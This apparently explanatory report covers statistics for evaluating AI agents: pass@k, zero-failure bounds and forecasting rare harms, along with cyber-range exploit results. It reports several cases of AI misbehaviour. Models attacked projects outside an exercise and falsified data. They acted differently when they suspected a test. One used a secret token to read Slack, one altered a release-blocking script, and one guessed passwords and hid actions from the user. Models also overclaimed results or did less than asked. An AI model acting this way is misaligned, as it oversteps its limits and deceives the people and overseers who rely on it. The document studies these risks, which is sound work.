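No group can contribute more than five successes, so Opus 5's 131 must come from at least 27 groups and could come from all 50. The result clearly supports the claim that Opus 5 can write such exploits, but it doesn't show whether the model can exploit nearly every group some of the time or about half of them every time. A defender deciding which flaws to fix first would need the count for each group. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which normally contains a successful exploit, so none of these scores measures the chance of taking over a real user's browser.

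UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent must chain many steps to reach a set goal. Anthropic reproduces the findings. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, in eight of ten attempts. On "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, only the older Claude Mythos Preview had ever succeeded, in three of ten attempts.

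Three successes in ten show that a model can do a task under the test conditions, provided that the judge is sound, because one genuine success is enough to prove it. The failures don't change that, but they do count against a claim that the model does the task reliably, since that claim concerns nearly every attempt. The table applies the method that Hariri and colleagues recommend to these results and to a third, 12 successes in 12, from the UK AISI test described below. The last two columns show what the intervals imply for ten further attempts.

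| Result | Success rate per attempt (95% interval) | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11–61% | 69% to almost 100% | Under 1% |
| 8 of 10 | 48–94% | Over 99% | 0.1–54% |
| 12 of 12 | 75–99.8% | Almost 100% | 6–98% |

Mythos Preview's three successes are strong evidence that it can do the task, but they are too few for it to be reliable. Opus 5 succeeded eight times, which still leaves its reliability in doubt. UK AISI claimed no more than this evidence supports when it judged Opus 5 "capable of attacking small enterprise networks with weak security" once the model has access.

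In the institute's results on a third range, "Doing Life", the best attempt and the average rank models differently. Opus 5 got further than any other model, reaching step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The best attempt is the better measure of how close models are to finishing the range, while the average is more useful to someone choosing a model to test their own network.

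Real intruders may not get ten attempts. UK AISI's ranges recorded detections, but nobody acted on them. If a real security team would stop an intruder after one failed attempt, the relevant figure for Mythos Preview is its 30% success rate on a single attempt, rather than its near-certain success over ten.

### Twelve out of twelve on Zero Energy

In December 2026, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a harder range consisting of a company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, breached the network in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, that a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

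When every attempt succeeds, pass@1, pass@12 and pass^12 are all 100%, so the test conditions matter more than the choice of metric. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Another 12 runs with the same error would make the estimated success rate more precise, but wouldn't show whether the model needed the head start.

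A report can select a low cost from repeated runs, just as it can select a success. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from the fastest run, which Thesis9 puts at 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50. The institute's accompanying post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, gives a median cost of $168. The median is the better guide to what one attempt costs an attacker. It is also close to the cost of one success here, because no attempts failed. At a 30% success rate, an attacker would have to pay for 3.3 runs on average to get one success.

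### Misbehaviour without an attacker

When assessors test whether a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for, they mostly report a rate per run. UK AISI, for example, ran simulated hacking exercises for OpenAI's card. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

The risk of an attack depends on the number of runs as well as the rate per run. At a rate of two in 500, a company that ran 1,000 similar exercises could expect about four such attacks and would have a 98% chance of at least one.

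A very large sample can give a precise failure rate for a test without showing how the model behaves elsewhere. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task and in none of 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm this would do. If those 20,000 runs were independent, the true rate in that setting is probably below 0.015%. Apollo also found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, including in 41% of samples at one high setting. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, more runs of the same test would repeat the same underestimate. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates as strong evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

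### What European and American guidance asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For the most serious risks, developers following the Code should use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting computing time, tools, scaffolding and further training. This elicitation should at least match what the relevant misusers could manage, and should also reflect how people are expected to use the model. Evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. The Code does not specify how many attempts to run or whether to use pass@k or pass^k.

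The Code gives guidance on k only once an assessor has described the attacker or user. One attempt would be too few to assess the risk from a criminal group that could afford 500 and recognise a success. For a product that makes one attempt, the requirement to reflect expected use points to pass@1.

American guidance also leaves the number of attempts open. NIST's draft allows for best-case or worst-case assessments, and CAISI has favoured repeated attempts since its hijacking test. The international network advises matching the method to the aim, but two assessors with the same aim can still pick different values of k.

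The number of attempts an evaluator runs is a separate choice from k. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, which runs more repeats where results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough. This can save money, but evaluators still have to decide whether the attacker has ten attempts or 10,000.

Under any of this guidance, Anthropic could have published Opus 5's 0.56% hijacking rate in coding and left out the figure of 13 scenarios out of 40. A rule requiring developers to publish the number of successes for each task would prevent that.

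## Evidence from systems in use

Agent tests such as τ-bench and Thinkingbox-Bench repeat each task eight or twenty times, while a system in use may handle thousands of requests a day. A system can get a perfect score over so few attempts and still fail more often than most companies would accept. Developers and their customers therefore also use larger samples, records of real work and limits on what an agent may do on its own.

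### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

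| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | about 3,100 |
| 20 | 14% | about 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

An agent that passes a task eight times out of eight could still fail it nearly a third of the time. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

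A good agent can easily fail such a strict test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the claimed maximum, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 attempts without a failure. The evaluator could allow one failure, but would then need about 4,740 attempts to support the same claim.

How the attempts are spread across tasks matters as much as their number. If all 3,000 attempts repeat one task, they provide no evidence about any other. If the agent makes ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, and always passes or always fails any given task, the repeats add nothing, and the test can show at best that the agent fails no more than 1% of tasks. A company with a varied workload should draw 3,000 different requests at random from real traffic and try each once.

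The bound also assumes an accurate judge. If the judge detects only half of all failures, a failure rate of 0.2% is still plausible after 3,000 attempts with no detected failures.

### An old problem in software engineering

Engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered whether testing could show that software was safe enough to control an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

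Developers usually fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also considered predicting reliability from the rate of improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear in testing.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and the use of good engineering practice. It also concludes that combining several kinds of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can justify, but not enough for the most critical systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical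 testing at its most demanding level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Simple software is easier to test than an agent, because nobody can list every message that a customer might send to an agent. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that many programs built into devices are small enough to be tested millions of times, and that testers can try some of them on every possible input. Its example program takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off settings, and an ordinary 32-core computer could try all of the roughly 134 million combinations within 24 hours.

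Most agents don't need the reliability of flight controls, and they are much cheaper to copy. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system with expensive backup hardware. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so time is a smaller obstacle than it was in 1993. At $2 an attempt, the 3,000 attempts needed to claim 99.9% reliability would cost $6,000, and the three million needed to claim a one-in-a-million failure rate would cost $6 million. Making the attempts resemble real use and marking them correctly is harder. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether a program's answer is right can take much longer than running the program.

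### Matching the test to its users

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies these older methods to language models. A reliability claim needs an *operational profile*, which describes what a particular group of users asks for and how often. In earlier research, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a company's requests resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the model's success rate should be about 87%. If the proportions are reversed, it should be about 59%.

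Many tests are designed to find failures rather than estimate how common they are. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. The number of faults a red team finds is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary users will experience a failure.

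Zhao's example of a proper claim concerns a support agent that answers billing questions but can't change accounts. The company would accept the agent only if it were 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes (an illustrative threshold) end in a serious failure, such as wrong advice about a bill, disclosure of private information or a false report that the problem is solved. By the zero-failure formula, 119 representative conversations without a serious failure would support the claim. With one serious failure, the company would need 188 conversations.

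Such evidence applies only to the version the company tested. A new model, changed instructions or a different mix of customers can invalidate it, so Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests. A company that replaces its model every month may therefore struggle to collect enough evidence for a very high reliability claim before the next change.

### Forecasting failures that a test never shows

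Some harmful responses are so rare that a developer may see none in testing but several in the first week of public use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to predict these responses from queries that appear safe.

The researchers start with a sample of queries and estimate the *elicitation probability* of each, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query that elicits the behaviour once in a thousand responses will usually look as safe in a single trial as one that does so once in a million, but it is much more worrying. They then take the ten highest probabilities in the sample, measure how quickly these rise as queries become rarer, and extend that trend to a much larger number of queries.

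Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

The constants b and c come from the ten highest probabilities. The formula is based on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, or 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−4. Looking at queries ten times rarer shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have a probability of at least 1.7%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no harmful responses could therefore expect a set of 100,000 to contain a query that elicits one about once in 60 tries.

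Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. Sampling enough responses to measure tiny probabilities would have taken too much computation, so the researchers mostly calculated the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

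Across all the sample sizes they tried, this figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. For a safety assessor, underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error. The method did this in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten highest.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a key term from the instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

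They also used it to forecast harmful choices that nobody had requested. A model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of background instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had made the harmful choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 points. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

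Small risks also add up across different queries. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful response could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. A test that repeats a single query would miss this combined risk.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones and that attackers do not adapt, but adaptive attackers have often done much better than fixed attacks. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a popular system may receive billions. The zero-failure bound needs no assumption about how the highest probabilities grow, but it is much less informative. If a test takes one response to each of 1,000 queries and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or about 270 failures in 90,000 queries.

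### Replaying employees' work

OpenAI estimated how GPT-6 Astra would behave once deployed by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstruction of the employee's files. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

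| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

In one of the serious cases, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system. In another, it changed a script that blocked the release of unreviewed code.

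A sample this large can measure rates that a small test would miss. If the tasks are independent, Astra's rate of serious flags is probably between 0.04% and 0.09%. A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six serious flags a day. A narrower test measured whether an agent would try to get round a second model's refusal to approve a command. Astra never did, while Sol did in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI warns that such a result doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction, and there were cases in the simulation where Astra didn't.

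The simulated tools were fairly realistic. When a judge model compared real and simulated records of the same tasks, it mistook Astra's simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Leaving out tasks where Astra or Sol mentioned a test hardly changed the comparison between them. Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% when all tasks were included.

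The detection method may have favoured Astra. The monitor relied on each model's written reasoning, and in other tests in the same system card, Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to missed cases.

The simulation also replaced only the last turn of each conversation, so the rate for a whole task could be higher. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because customers may give the agent different work.

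For someone deciding whether to leave Astra unattended, the simulation gives a useful estimate of how often Astra seriously oversteps its instructions on varied coding work. It doesn't measure how often Astra completes the work correctly, so an agent could avoid every flag and still write code that fails.

### Monitoring real traffic

Monitoring avoids the need for simulated tools. Anthropic checked internal use of Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). The rate of answers that misled the user about how the model had reached them was also below 0.01%.

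In one case, after its normal tool failed, Opus 5 opened a website with a command-line tool, against its instructions, and did not tell the user. In another, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

A rate per completion can make failures look rarer than they are for a user, because an agent may need many completions to finish one task. If a task takes 100 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of such an attempt, about 1% of tasks will contain at least one. Anthropic's per-completion figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.063%, which counts final turns, covers different behaviour and comes from a simulation.

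The rate also includes only the cases the monitor caught. If the monitor caught one case in five, the true rate would be five times as high. The data also included some test transcripts and traffic from earlier versions of Opus 5, so the rate doesn't purely reflect ordinary use of the finished model.

These figures mostly leave out ordinary mistakes. Staff who tried Opus 5 complained of overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and outside testers found that it sometimes did less than they had asked. There is no published rate for these problems, but they could matter more to a company running an agent unattended than rare attempts to avoid a network filter. Anthropic also had another Claude model review a draft of the assessment. According to that review, the draft understated internal measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later withdrew.

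### How companies limit their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or on trial with users, and many questions had fewer than 86 answers.

Reliability was the main difficulty these developers reported, but 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of tasks for measuring it. Those teams compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the system in use. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method.

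The teams also kept tasks short. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Mistakes become more likely as steps add up, but a person who corrects them every ten steps can keep them from spoiling the rest of the task.

Other limits reduce the harm that a mistake can do. One team's agent investigates technical faults but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Other teams test an agent's changes in an isolated copy before applying them to the live system. About half of the agents in the survey served the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said that mistakes in internal use do less damage and that experts are nearby to notice them. With limits like these, an agent with a modest pass^k can still be useful.

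Feedback from real use can arrive too late to prevent harm. Pan and colleagues describe AI agents used in insurance whose errors are noticed only after they cause financial losses or delay approval of a patient's treatment. Coding agents are an exception, because developers can compile a program and run its tests immediately.

The survey is better evidence of what teams do than of how common each practice is. Even if the 31 respondents had been a random sample, the true share relying on human checks could be anywhere from 57% to 86%. But the researchers recruited people through events and professional networks, and some companies would not take part. Respondents described their own systems, and nobody measured how often those systems failed. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026) has a similar limitation, since it relies on ratings from 80 builders of software-engineering agents of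 how effective various practices were.

The results also describe agents built on models from 2025. Teams may have relaxed some limits since then, but people still review agents' work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the payments company Stripe that each week it merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by people.

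### Setting the pass mark first

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard way for banks to describe and test an agent. Their working draft, dated September 2026, comes partly from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. A bank would state how much the agent does on its own, what work it handles, which actions it may take and what controls are in place. Before testing, evaluators would decide how many times to run each test and set minimum results, called *floors*. An agent that misses a safety floor would not receive a profile, however good its average.

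Setting the floor first prevents an evaluator from choosing a favourable result afterwards. If the rule is eight successes in a row, an agent that fails 10% of the time has a 43% chance of passing. If the bank can repeat the whole test up to five times and report the best result, the chance rises to 94%. The bank would then be applying pass@5 to a test meant to measure pass^8.

The draft lets the people who plan each test set the numbers, and a minimum requirement may be less strict than it sounds. For example, passing a requirement of no unauthorised payments in 300 runs supports a failure rate of at most 1%. A bank that needs a rate of 0.1% would have to require about 3,000 clean runs or rely on its controls to stop some of the mistakes.

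One such control is a person who approves each payment. Hsu and colleagues would test whether approval is more than a formality by measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change a proposal. Occasionally, they would also insert incorrect proposals, with the payment blocked in advance, to see whether reviewers notice.

Testing the agent and the reviewers separately could take far fewer runs. If the agent makes no wrong payments in 299 runs, its error rate is probably at most 1%. If the reviewers catch all 29 planted errors, they probably miss at most 10%. Together, these results suggest at most 0.1% of payments will be both wrong and approved. Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%, rather than 95%, because either limit could be wrong.

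The calculation assumes that reviewers catch the agent's real errors as often as the planted ones, but the agent's most plausible mistakes may be much harder to spot. Replacing the reviewers with a second AI model would create a similar problem, because both models might misread the same invoice. Butler and Finelli raised this objection in 1993 to running several separately written programs and letting them outvote a faulty one. They argued that the programs might share mistakes, and that no practical amount of testing could show that they fail independently often enough for life-critical use.
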